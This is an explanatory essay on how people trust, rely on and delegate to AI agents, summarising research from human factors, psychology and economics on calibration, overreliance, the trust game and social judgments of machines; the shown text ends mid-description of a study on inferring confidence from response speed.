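# Social science and trustworthy AI agents: how people trust, rely on and study them

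## What trust, reliance and delegation mean with AI agents

AI agents are software systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, such as searching the web, running code, sending messages or buying things. The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines an agent as a compound software system, containing one or more AI models, that operates in an environment and takes actions within it. The person an agent acts for is its principal. Engineers can help judge whether a principal has good reason to depend on an agent by measuring how often it fails. Someone also has to decide which tasks to hand over and how closely to watch the agent. Psychologists, human-factors researchers, economists, sociologists and philosophers had studied such decisions for decades before today's agents existed.

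Social scientists study how people trust and rely on AI agents, how agents change the way people treat each other, and how well methods made for studying people test the agents themselves. The field is divided among four views: that trust should match what the machine can do, that people judge machines as they judge people, that trust is properly placed in the makers and institutions behind the machine, and that researchers should treat agents as research subjects and study their behavior.

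### Advising and acting

Suppose a woman has to fly to Lisbon for her sister's wedding. She asks a chatbot for a flight, and it suggests one that lands at noon on Friday. She remembers that the ceremony starts at eleven that day and picks an earlier flight. Now suppose she gives the same request to an agent. It opens the airline's site, chooses the noon flight, pays with her saved card and sends her the receipt. The same AI model could run in both systems and make the same mistake, but with the agent she finds out only after the ticket has been paid for, and the fare may not be refundable.

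The chatbot case is advice taking, because she sees a suggestion and then decides whether to adopt it. The agent case is delegation, because she hands over the task before she sees what the agent will do. Many arrangements fall between the two, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts them by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help, while a consultant lets the agent plan and work and gives it feedback along the way. The essay treats the user's role as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so even a very capable agent can stop and ask before each step. If the Lisbon agent showed the woman the flight and waited for her approval before paying, that last step would be close to advice again.

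Most existing evidence concerns advice. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) cites a systematic review of research on AI-assisted decisions in which delegation appeared in only a small fraction of the interaction patterns. Findings about how people treat an AI's suggestions therefore may not hold for what they let an agent do.

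### Two definitions of trust

The most cited definition of trust comes from management studies. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), written with supervisors and employees in mind, defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to them, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not they can monitor or control the other. This last condition fits AI agents well, because someone who watches an agent's every click has little need to trust it.

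Their definition also requires an identifiable other party that seems to act with a will of its own. They point out that a farmer who plants before the rains takes a risk but does not trust the weather. Software agents fall somewhere between a colleague and the weather, and some philosophers hold that it is a mistake to talk of trusting a machine at all.

The second definition comes from engineers who studied autopilots, ship navigation and factory control. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a machine or another human acting for the person. Lee and See call trust an attitude, where Mayer and colleagues call it a willingness, to keep it separate from beliefs, intentions and behaviour. In their account, beliefs lead to attitudes, which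 lead to intentions and then to behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on. Inferring trust from use would therefore confuse it with workload or with the operator's confidence in their own skill.

*Trust Us*, a short paper that compares the two definitions, links them by describing how a person weighs trust as an attitude against the risk they perceive and arrives at trust as an intention. For most purposes, it is enough to use what the definitions share, which is that trust is the attitude of being willing to depend on another party when the outcome is uncertain and one could be harmed. Reliance is the observable act of using a system's output or leaving a task to it, whatever the person's attitude.

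Mayer and colleagues also proposed a model of what produces trust and what trust leads to, and much of the later work on AI borrows from it. In this model, trust depends partly on three qualities that the trusting party perceives in the other. Ability is competence in a particular domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the other party seems to want to do the trusting party good, apart from any profit to itself. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting party accepts. Trust also depends on the trusting party's own propensity to trust, which varies from person to person. The woman might think that the flight agent finds good fares (ability), suspect that it favours airlines that pay its maker a commission (a doubt about benevolence), and believe that it will keep to the budget she set (integrity). A serious doubt about any one of the three qualities can undermine trust.

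The person then takes the risk only if their trust is greater than the risk they perceive. This explains why someone would let an agent buy a £15 train ticket but not a £3,000 holiday, even if they trust it equally in both cases. The outcome affects how the person sees the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity, so trust grows or shrinks with experience.

Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from cooperation. People cooperate with colleagues they distrust when a manager will punish double-dealing, because the threat removes most of the risk. A principal who gives an agent a card with a £50 limit may similarly be relying on the limit rather than on trust in the agent. The model also predicts that good conduct under strong controls builds little trust, because it looks like a response to the controls. Someone who has approved each of an agent's purchases may have learned rather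 little about how it would behave unsupervised.

### Where trustworthiness, trust and behaviour part

People use "trust" to mean several things at once. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychological literature, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) separate four. Actual trustworthiness is the set of properties that justify depending on a system. Perceived trustworthiness is a person's impression of those properties. Trust is an attitude, the willingness to depend on the system, and trusting behaviour is what the person then does. In the standard account each leads to the next, but none guarantees the next.

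The flight agent shows how the first link can fail. Suppose it gets the date wrong in one booking out of twenty, but its confirmations are always equally fluent and assured. The woman has used it four times without trouble and thinks it faultless. Her impression reflects the prose and a short lucky run rather than the error rate. Improvements can go unnoticed in the same way. Developers have worked hard to make AI systems easier to interpret, which ought to help people see whether a system deserves trust, but Everett and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether interpretability raises trust at all.

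The second link fails for her brother. He has read the same confirmations and agrees that the agent is competent and honest, but his propensity to trust is low, so he will not let any software use his bank card. Everett and colleagues report that people's ratings of an AI's ability do not perfectly match their ratings of trust in it, which is what one would expect if many people were like him.

People's trust in an agent does not always match their behaviour. The woman may be willing to use the agent and still book by hand, because setting it up takes longer than the booking. Her colleague may distrust the agent and use it anyway, with thirty trips to arrange by five o'clock. Everett and colleagues cite research showing both patterns. In some studies, people said they trusted an AI system but did not use it. In a cross-cultural study, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human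 ones, yet changed their judgements about as much after advice from either.

A recent experiment shows how hard such gaps are to interpret. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with an AI chatbot, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People rated the AI advisers 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human ones, a large difference. But donations differed little, averaging £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

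The experiment shows that people can rate an adviser as highly trustworthy without changing their behaviour. It does not show that perceived trustworthiness has no effect on what people do, because the AI and human advisers gave almost the same advice. When they named a figure, it averaged £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for the humans, so people would have made about the same choice whether they followed the trusted AI or a less trusted stranger. The experiment provides less evidence about what happens when a trusted AI recommends something that a person would not otherwise have done.

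### How researchers measure them

Researchers can assess actual trustworthiness by testing the system. To study the other three, they need human participants, and the measure they choose largely determines which of the three they are studying.

The most common tool for measuring trust is the self-report scale, a set of statements that people rate for agreement. Everett and colleagues compare twelve such scales, with 3 to 40 items each. A widely used 12-item scale for automation includes "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive". The first item is close to measuring trust itself and the second to measuring perceived trustworthiness, but the scale has no subscales to separate them. It also mixes performance trust, the belief that a system is able and reliable, with moral trust, the belief that it is honest and well-meaning. Someone who finds an agent skilled but dishonest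 could therefore get the same score as someone who finds it sincere but inept. Only six of the twelve scales have items on both performance and morality, so whether a study picks up doubts about honesty can depend on which scale it uses.

Scales capture what people say. Researchers who want to see influence on a decision often use weight of advice, a measure that Harvey and Fischer introduced in 1997. A participant makes a first estimate of some quantity, sees the advice, and makes a final estimate. Then:

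weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a man thinks his used car is worth £6,000. An AI tells him £8,000, and he settles on £6,500. He has moved £500 of a possible £2,000, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean he ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 would mean he adopted its figure. If the AI had also said £6,000, the formula would divide by zero and the case would be left out of the analysis, even though the agreement might well have made him more confident.

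*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, explains that when advice is well meant and independent of one's own first estimate, it is generally rational to move about halfway towards it (a weight of 0.5), because averaging two independent guesses cancels part of the error in each. But people tend to give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's, as Yaniv (2004) found in *Receiving Other People's Advice*. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants moved on average 0.38 of the way towards the recommendation of a company's AI.

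A weight of one half suits an adviser about as accurate as oneself, but a much better adviser deserves more. The weight also doesn't measure whether moving was wise. The man's weight of advice is 0.25 whatever the car is really worth. If it is worth £7,800, he should have moved a good deal further. If it is worth £5,900, his first estimate was only £100 out, and following the advice has put him £600 out.

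Many of the tasks people now give AI don't have numerical answers. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) had participants write plans and measured reliance as the similarity between the AI's text and the text they submitted. When participants had asked for the AI's plan, 53% of their answers were more than 80% similar to it, compared with 5% when they had declined it. This is still advice taking, because participants could see the AI's plan before they submitted anything.

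To measure delegation, researchers have to let people choose whether to hand over a task. Chiatti and colleagues came close by asking people what they would choose for a similar task in future. Their 56 participants, nearly all young engineers and computer scientists, each watched seven short videos and answered a question about each, then saw an answer that they believed came from an AI. Each time, they rated their trust from 0 to 4 and chose one of three options for the future task: reject the AI's help, use it but check the result, or delegate fully. Over 392 trials, they chose checking 59% of the time, rejection 29% and full delegation 12%. When a person's trust rating was one point above their own average, the odds that they chose to give the AI more control were about fifteen times higher. Even so, people chose to keep some control in 79% of the trials with a trust rating of 3 or 4,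 and they chose checking in 37 of the 64 trials with a rating of 4.

So a high trust score did not mean that someone would choose to give up control, at least in this group. However, the choice was hypothetical. Participants did not hand over a real task or face the consequences of a mistake, and they could say they would check without having to do it.

People can say they trust someone without risking anything, so economists measure trust with money at stake. Their standard instrument is the trust game, or investment game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in 1995. EconPort's *Investment Game*, a page in a teaching handbook on experimental economics, gives the usual rules. Two strangers each start with $10. The first decides how much to send to the second, and the experimenter triples that amount. The second then decides how much to send back, which is not multiplied, and the game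 ends.

Suppose the first player sends $6. The second receives $18 and now holds $28. If she returns $9, he finishes with $13 and she with $19, both more than they started with. If she returns nothing, he finishes with $4 and she with $28. A purely selfish second player would return nothing, and a first player who expected that would send nothing. Researchers use the amount sent to measure trust and the amount returned to measure trustworthiness.

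Most people do not play selfishly. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* reports that in the original experiment, 30 of 32 first players sent money, $5.16 on average, although the players were anonymous and met only once. First players lost about 50 cents on average. The game is an imperfect measure of trust, since a generous person may send money without expecting any of it back. Experimenters can estimate how much of the sending is generosity by running a version in which the second player cannot return anything. Some researchers have now used an AI as the second player, which adds a further difficulty because an AI is unlikely to value money as people do.

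Li, Wu and colleagues, in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, add bodily signals to the measures of trust. Lower skin conductance, for example, has been associated with higher trust in automation. Such signals can track trust from moment to moment, which a questionnaire at the end of a session cannot do, but they don't directly show whether a person would decide to hand over a task.

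### Overreliance and underreliance

None of these measures alone shows whether a person was right to rely on the system, because that also requires knowing whether the system was right. In the simplest case, an AI gives a correct or incorrect answer and a person accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Person follows the AI | Person rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
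| AI is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Lee and See give examples of both errors that predate AI agents. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost much of the benefit.

Both terms describe behaviour. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that overreliance is an act, not a feeling. A programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole has overrelied on the AI, whatever she thinks of it. Excessive trust is one cause, but people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload.

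Judging one case at a time, as the table does, can be misleading. Suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 cases, and a person working alone is right in 80. If she always follows the AI, she overrelies on it five times but still gets 15 more cases right than she would alone. Whether she can do even better depends on whether she can spot the five errors without rejecting many correct answers, and on how much effort the checking takes.

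Delegation is even harder to fit into the table, because the person has no answer to accept or reject when deciding whether to delegate. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore count a second kind of overreliance, delegating to a system when one should not have. A single booking, good or bad, does not prove whether the woman was right to use the flight agent. That depends on how the agent performs over many such trips compared with how she would have managed, and on how serious a mistake would be. The opposite error, underreliance, is harder to see because when her brother books his own flight, nobody learns what the agent would have chosen for him. To measure it, an experimenter has to run the agent on his task anyway and compare the results.

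## The view that trust should match what the machine can do

Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, think overreliance and underreliance can both come from the same mismatch between how far a person trusts a system and how well it performs. The crew that relied on a broken navigation system and the mill operators who rejected useful controllers both misjudged their equipment. Lee and See therefore tell designers to aim for appropriate trust, "not greater trust". Researchers call the match between trust and performance calibration. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, credit Muir with describing this ideal in 1987.

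On this view, a rise in trust is good only if people trusted the system too little before. If a company reports that its customers trust its agent more than they did last year, that alone doesn't show an improvement.

### From the control room to a theory of misuse

The view grew out of work on factories and cockpits. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) discussed process plants, where engineers had automated normal running and expected a human operator to watch the system and take over when something went wrong. Engineers may want to remove the operator because they think people are unreliable, but they can automate only what they know how to automate, so the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks. Bainbridge also argued that automation makes people worse at taking over.

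Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level in a few moves, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long time only watching, the expert may control the plant like a beginner, and he has to take over when something has already gone wrong. He also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get that feel.

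Monitoring a machine is also hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch something effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, the operator cannot check each decision as it comes.

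Bainbridge suggested alarms for rare events and regular practice by hand or on a simulator. She also wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously" instead of hiding a growing fault by compensating for it. She thought the most successful systems might need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice. Her argument also applies to someone who lets an agent write all their code for a year and then has to find a bug that the agent can't.

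In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied why operators switch automation on or off. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments in which people ran a simulated pasteurization plant with three automatic controllers. They could use the controllers or work by hand, and they rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control as faults came and went. Operators tended to use automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and to work by hand when their self-confidence was higher. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in their use of the controllers, which is a close fit for a model of human behaviour, although the individual biases supplied part of it.

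People who compare a machine with themselves can misjudge either one. Lee and See describe a study in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated aid, even though the aid copied their behaviour and performed just as well as they did. In another study, a car navigation system's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were more confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

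In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley sorted what people do with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to miss failures or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this will affect the people who work with it. The operator's job then becomes whatever tasks have not been automated, as Bainbridge had complained. Abuse can also encourage misuse and disuse.

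Alarms are a simple example. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in 1% of normal hours. Over 1,000 hours it will sound about 11 times, and only one of those will signal a real fault. The maker can truthfully say that the alarm is right 99% of the time, yet an operator will soon learn to ignore it. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and they trace many of them to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. The operator's distrust is then a fairly sensible response to the designer's mistake.

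### What good trust consists of

Lee and See turned this work into a general account in 2004. They distinguish three kinds of information that people base their trust on. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the person is using it as the designers intended.

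These correspond to the ability, integrity and benevolence that Mayer and colleagues described in people, except that Lee and See look for purpose in the designers' intentions, because they hold that automation has none of its own. For the agent that books flights, performance would be its record of correct bookings, and process would include whether it rechecks the date before paying. Its purpose might be to find cheap holiday fares, which would be a reason to be cautious about using it to plan a trip with complicated visa rules.

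A person can rely on one basis for trust when another is missing. New users have no record to go on, but they may have read what a system is for. Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators who had read such a description began with a high level of trust in the system's purpose. Trust that rests on only one basis tends to be fragile. If a woman trusts the flight agent only because its last four bookings were right, one bad booking removes her only reason to trust it. If she also knows how it chooses flights, she may be able to predict when the mistake is likely to recur. Experiments on industrial controllers support this. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error, and people kept using faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand.

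Lee and See also set out three qualities of good trust:

- Calibration is the match between the level of trust and the system's capability.
- Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If one agent gets 60% of bookings right and another 95%, and a person trusts them about equally, her trust has poor resolution.
- Specificity is how closely trust follows particular functions of a system (functional specificity) and changes in its capability over time (temporal specificity). Someone whose trust has high functional specificity might trust an agent to find fares but not to interpret visa rules.

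Temporal specificity has a mathematical form. From a time-series analysis of the plant experiments, Lee and See report that a fault affects trust most at once and that the effect then fades roughly exponentially. For a brief fault, one can write:

trust still lost = initial loss × e^(−t/τ)

Here t is the time since the fault, and τ (tau) is a constant that describes how slowly trust adjusts. If an operator's trust drops by 20 points and τ is three runs of the plant, about 7 points of the loss remain after three runs. With a smaller τ, trust would follow the machine's current condition more closely.

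People also differ in how much they trust automation to begin with. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites Hoff and Bashir's (2015) framework, which divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as task difficulty and the person's workload. Learned trust comes from the person's knowledge and experience of the system.

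Learned trust is the layer that can follow a system's record, but it depends on experience with the system. Lee and See describe how this can cause trust to diverge between two operators with slightly different dispositions. One switches the automation on, sees it work and comes to trust it more, while the other works by hand and never finds out how good it is. The problem is worse for automation that acts than for automation that informs. A person can watch a system highlight possible targets without relying on it, but has to let an automatic controller run a pump to see how it performs. Most of what AI agents do is closer to acting than to informing.

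### Complacency and divided attention

Complacency is the decline in checking that follows when a system is usually right. The evidence suggests that it comes more from divided attention than from laziness or credulity. Lee and See review experiments in which people monitored automation for failures. People caught almost all of the failures when monitoring was their only task, but fewer when they had other tasks and the automation was highly reliable. To test whether this was due to inexperienced participants or an unrealistic number of failures, researchers repeated the work with highly experienced pilots and with infrequent faults, and found the same pattern.

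Personality explains less of people's complacency towards automation than one might expect. In one study, when the system's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of such complacency detected 53.4% of failures, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. If complacency were mainly a trait that the scale measured, the high scorers should have detected fewer failures.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explained complacency as an effect of attention. When several tasks compete for attention, people take it away from the one that seems to need it least, and a system that is usually right seems to need very little. This can be reasonable. Lee and See mention Moray's argument that operators who check rarely may be weighing the effort of checking against the chance of a failure, in which case a missed failure does not prove that they were careless.

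The attention account does not fit easily with Bainbridge's claim that nobody can watch a quiet display for more than half an hour, since people with no other task caught nearly every failure. Perhaps this is because failures are more frequent in laboratory sessions than in real plants. Both accounts imply that telling people to be careful will not be enough. In one flight simulation, participants took over engine monitoring from the automation for ten minutes and were then substantially better at detecting its later failures. Programmers who approve a coding agent's actions while doing other work divide their attention much as these participants did.

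### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time on one kind of task and 50% of the time on another. A person working alone is right 70% of the time on both, and the two kinds are equally common. Her results depend on when she relies on the AI:

| | First kind | Second kind | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rely on the AI | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |
| Never rely on it | 70% | 70% | 70% |
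| Rely on it for the first kind only | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Rely on it for the second kind only | 70% | 50% | 60% |

Suppose she knows that the AI's average accuracy is 72.5%. Her trust in the system as a whole is then perfectly calibrated, and since 72.5% is better than her own 70%, she reasonably relies on it every time and gains 2.5 percentage points. If she knew where the AI was strong, she would gain 12.5 points. This difference is why Lee and See ask for specificity as well as calibration.

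She does not need to sort the tasks perfectly. If she recognises each kind correctly 80% of the time, she will be right on 90% of the first kind and 66% of the second, or 78% overall. In this example, sorting beats relying on the AI for everything as long as she recognises the kind correctly more than about 56% of the time.

When one system does several tasks, people's judgment of its accuracy on one task seems to carry over partly to the next. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 participants work with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI's accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. When a participant's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Within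 a task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, implies. If the evidence justified a move from 60% to 80%, they would have moved to about 70%.

Participants in the experiment either accepted the AI's output or acted on their own, which is closer to taking advice than to delegation, the term used by Biswas and colleagues. They argue that a rational user would judge the AI afresh with each task. That seems too strict, because a system that is good at one thing may well be good at others, and participants had no way of knowing in advance that this one wasn't. Their slow updating is harder to excuse. Participants' reliance depended mainly on how accurate they believed the AI was, and less on their confidence in themselves, so an outdated belief could lead directly to a bad decision.

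In the pasteurization plant, by contrast, a fault in one controller did not reduce operators' trust in other controllers that worked independently. One possible reason for the difference is that the plant's controllers were visibly separate, while a multipurpose AI presents every task through the same interface.

### General-purpose agents

Human-factors researchers now apply this framework to AI agents, and *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes calibrating trust in them as a central challenge for the field. But the framework was developed for machines with a few known functions. An agent that can book a flight, rewrite a contract and delete old files has no single level of reliability for trust to match, and its user may not know how to divide its work into types of task.

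Defenders can reply that this is a reason for more specificity, which is already part of the theory. Lee and See recommend showing users how a system's past performance varied with the situation, and training them to recognise situations in which it does badly. In a study they cite, pilots divided their attention better between a display's predictions of aircraft movements and the raw data when they knew that the display was not fully reliable. Such information and training should help wherever developers can find categories that users will recognise. They help much less if an agent handles one contract well and misreads the next for reasons that neither the user nor developer can see.

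New releases can also make users' knowledge of an agent out of date. A user may spend months learning where an agent fails, and then its maker replaces the model behind it. Because the name and interface stay the same, the user has little reason to start learning again, and the Biswas experiment suggests that the old beliefs would persist for some time anyway. The National Academies describe a related problem, concept drift, in which the system stays the same but the world changes, so the situations it learned from no longer match current ones. Someone who understood how the agent works might be able to predict the effects of a change. However, Lee and See acknowledge that the most capable automation can be extremely hard to understand. They suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be the better choice because people can judge when to rely on it, though this advice is unlikely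 to appeal to many companies.

Rare but serious failures are even harder to judge from experience. If an agent makes a disastrous mistake once in 1,000 tasks, someone who has given it 100 tasks has about a 90% chance of never having seen one. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 tasks in a row without a disaster. Accuracy figures also treat all errors alike. An agent that saves its user £5 on each task but loses £10,000 once in every 1,000 leaves the user £5,000 worse off over those 1,000 tasks, even though it is right 99.9% of the time.

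Bainbridge had already argued that failures too fast for an operator to handle need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process. Applied to agents, this would mean limiting what an agent can do where a mistake would be disastrous, so that safety there does not depend on how well each user has calibrated their trust. This is consistent with the human-factors view, since Lee and See themselves consider completely reliable automation unachievable.

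A 2022 National Academies report, written largely with military teams in mind, goes further in revising the view. It cites conflicting results to conclude that calibrated trust alone is not enough for superior performance. If a person and an AI do well and badly on the same tasks, calibration matters little, because either would produce about the same result. A person may also be right to rely on an AI that does a task worse than she would, if this frees her for something more important.

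The report also questions the assumption that the person and the AI have the same goal. An AI may act on a wider range of information than its human teammate has, which may lead the teammate to distrust it even when it performs well. The committee therefore wants researchers to study trust as a process that develops over many interactions, and to measure cooperation as well as reliance. It asks designers to add directability, which lets people and AI influence each other's behaviour, and responsivity, which is how much the AI adapts to the person and the situation. A user who can redirect an agent halfway through a task has less need to predict its behaviour before delegating.

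These proposals extend the view beyond matching trust to accuracy, and they suit agents better than the older advice. But they are mostly research objectives that rest on the committee's judgement. Directability also depends on the user noticing that the agent needs redirecting, and a user busy with other work may not be watching.

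## The view that people judge machines as they judge people

Lee and See trace an automated system's purpose to its designers' intentions. Many social psychologists think that users judge the machine itself, much as they would judge a stranger, by asking whether it means them well and whether it can act on its intentions. A record of reliable performance is evidence only of the ability to act, so on this view reliability alone cannot explain why people trust one agent and not another.

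### Politeness to a computer

In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues tested whether people follow social rules with computers. People tend to give kinder opinions of an interviewer when he asks for them himself than when a third party asks. Nass and colleagues wanted to know whether people would be as tactful with a computer.

*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes their 1994 experiment in detail. In a tutoring session, a computer showed each student 20 facts about American culture, and the student rated how much they already knew about each. The computer then gave a 12-question test and marked it, displaying praise for its own teaching after each answer. Every student saw the same facts, questions and score of 8 out of 12. The students then rated the tutoring and the scoring on adjectives such as "helpful" and "fair".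 Some typed their ratings into the computer that had taught them, and others used an identical computer in the next room. The program used no faces or voices, and it called itself "this computer" rather than "I".

Students who answered on the same computer gave it an average rating of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from those who answered in the next room. The first group's ratings also varied less, which Nass and colleagues took as a sign that these students were telling white lies. The students used computers every day, so they probably did not think the computer had feelings to hurt.

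Reeves and Nass argued that human brains evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially, so social cues set off an automatic response. Nass and Moon (2000) put more weight on habit. *Towards a Sociolinguistics-Based Framework for the Study of Politeness in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) summarises their view that people have learned rules such as politeness so thoroughly that once a cue starts the "script", they stop looking for signs that it doesn't apply. The theory became known as "computers are social actors". *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review of research on conversational agents, notes that people also preferred computers that flattered them and cooperated more with a computer on their own colour-coded team.

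Reeves and Nass claimed that these responses held for everyone, whatever their age or knowledge. Heyselaar tested this by repeating the politeness experiment with 132 people in the Netherlands. The original comparison had only 10 people in each group. This time both groups gave the computer an average of 5.7, so there was no politeness effect, and the earlier sign of white lies was also gone.

Heyselaar attributes the original effect to novelty, because people in the early 1990s used computers mainly for email and word processing and were surprised by a machine that commented on their performance. But she also notes that people may now assume that all computers are connected, in which case her participants may have been polite in both rooms. Both of her groups scored close to the original polite group, which fits this idea, although raw scores collected 28 years apart in two countries are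 weak evidence. Chance may also have inflated the original difference, since each group had only ten people. Whatever the explanation, her result counts against the claim that the effect is universal and permanent.

### Ability, morality and warmth

In the modern version of the view, which does not depend on politeness, Everett and colleagues argue that people form impressions of an AI's competence and character from very limited information, as they do of each other. They cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

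Performance trust comes from the competence side of this impression, and moral trust comes from the character side. Moral trust doesn't require the AI to have morals, only that the person evaluates it as if it did.

How much each kind counts depends on the system. In another preprint that Everett and colleagues describe, both kinds predicted overall trust across 20 AI systems, but performance was the stronger predictor for Google Maps and morality for autonomous killer drones. A meta-analysis found a similar pattern, in which performance predicted trust in general algorithms and automated vehicles better than trust in social robots and chatbots. If these results extend to agents, people might trust an agent that sorts photographs on its record alone, but one that negotiates a salary would also have to seem honest.

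In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) varied competence and character separately in a trust game. Warmth here means how closely another party's goals match one's own. The researchers recruited 400 US residents as first players, who decide how much to send, and gave each 10 tokens worth a penny apiece.

Before deciding, each participant read a short description of the other player, who was either a human or an AI agent. The description presented this player as a "partner" who wanted what was best for the participant or an "opponent" who wanted what was best for themselves. It also rated the player's skill in the game as 1/10 or 10/10. The table shows the average number of tokens sent.

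| | Human | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Low warmth | 4.85 | 3.47 |
| High warmth | 6.31 | 6.32 |

Samson and Zaleskiewicz found that warmth made a difference of 2.85 tokens for AI agents and 1.46 for humans. High competence added only 0.67 tokens on average, with no significant difference between AI agents and humans. The researchers had expected competence to matter more than warmth for AI agents.

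The trust game, however, makes warmth matter more than competence, because returning money takes goodwill and hardly any skill. Competence might have mattered more if an incompetent partner could have lost the money by accident. It was also sensible to send less to someone who was openly self-interested. It is harder to explain why self-interest reduced trust in the AI agent more than in the human. Samson and Zaleskiewicz suggest that people fear AI with goals of its own. Participants may also have expected even a selfish person, but not a selfish machine, to care somewhat about fairness. The difference was only just statistically significant, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it much.

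A friendly manner differs from warmth in this sense and may affect trust much less. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which trust in a chatbot's moral advice depended less on whether it sounded friendly or logical than on whether its style suited the severity of the situation.

Some evidence also suggests that reliability matters to trust. *Research on factors affecting trust formation of generative AI agents* (Gong and Gong, 2026) surveyed 312 people in China who used AI to help build software but were not professional developers. Those who felt that the agent shared their intentions trusted it more, and perceived reliability accounted for a significant part of the link. But one of the three statements used to measure trust was "I believe the agent is reliable when processing my tasks", so trust and reliability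 were bound to be related. The users were also judging a coding tool, for which one would expect performance to matter most.

People also infer character from ability. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine studies with 3,895 participants in total. In one, participants read about either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI. Some read that a scientific breakthrough had raised Tom's or OmegaAI's intelligence from very low to superhuman, and they rated him or it as more moral than before. The increase was 0.89 points larger for OmegaAI on a seven-point scale. In later studies, Myers and Everett told participants that intelligence meant only skill at achieving one's goals, whatever those were, but participants still expected a more intelligent AI to care more about helping others and avoiding harm.

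An agent can be skilled at pursuing bad goals, as a talented fraudster is, so its performance may earn it moral trust that it does not deserve. However, a rise in the AI's morality increased participants' trust more than a rise in its intelligence did, and only the rise in morality made the AI seem less dangerous.

### Inferring confidence from speed

Listeners often take a person's hesitation before answering as a sign of doubt. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) investigated whether people interpret a machine's pauses the same way. Participants looked at pairs of grainy images and picked the one that contained a faint striped patch. They then watched two others do the same task, one described as another person and one as a robot, and rated from 0 to 100 how confident each seemed in each choice. The researchers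 generated both sets of choices and response times from the same record of a real person's performance.

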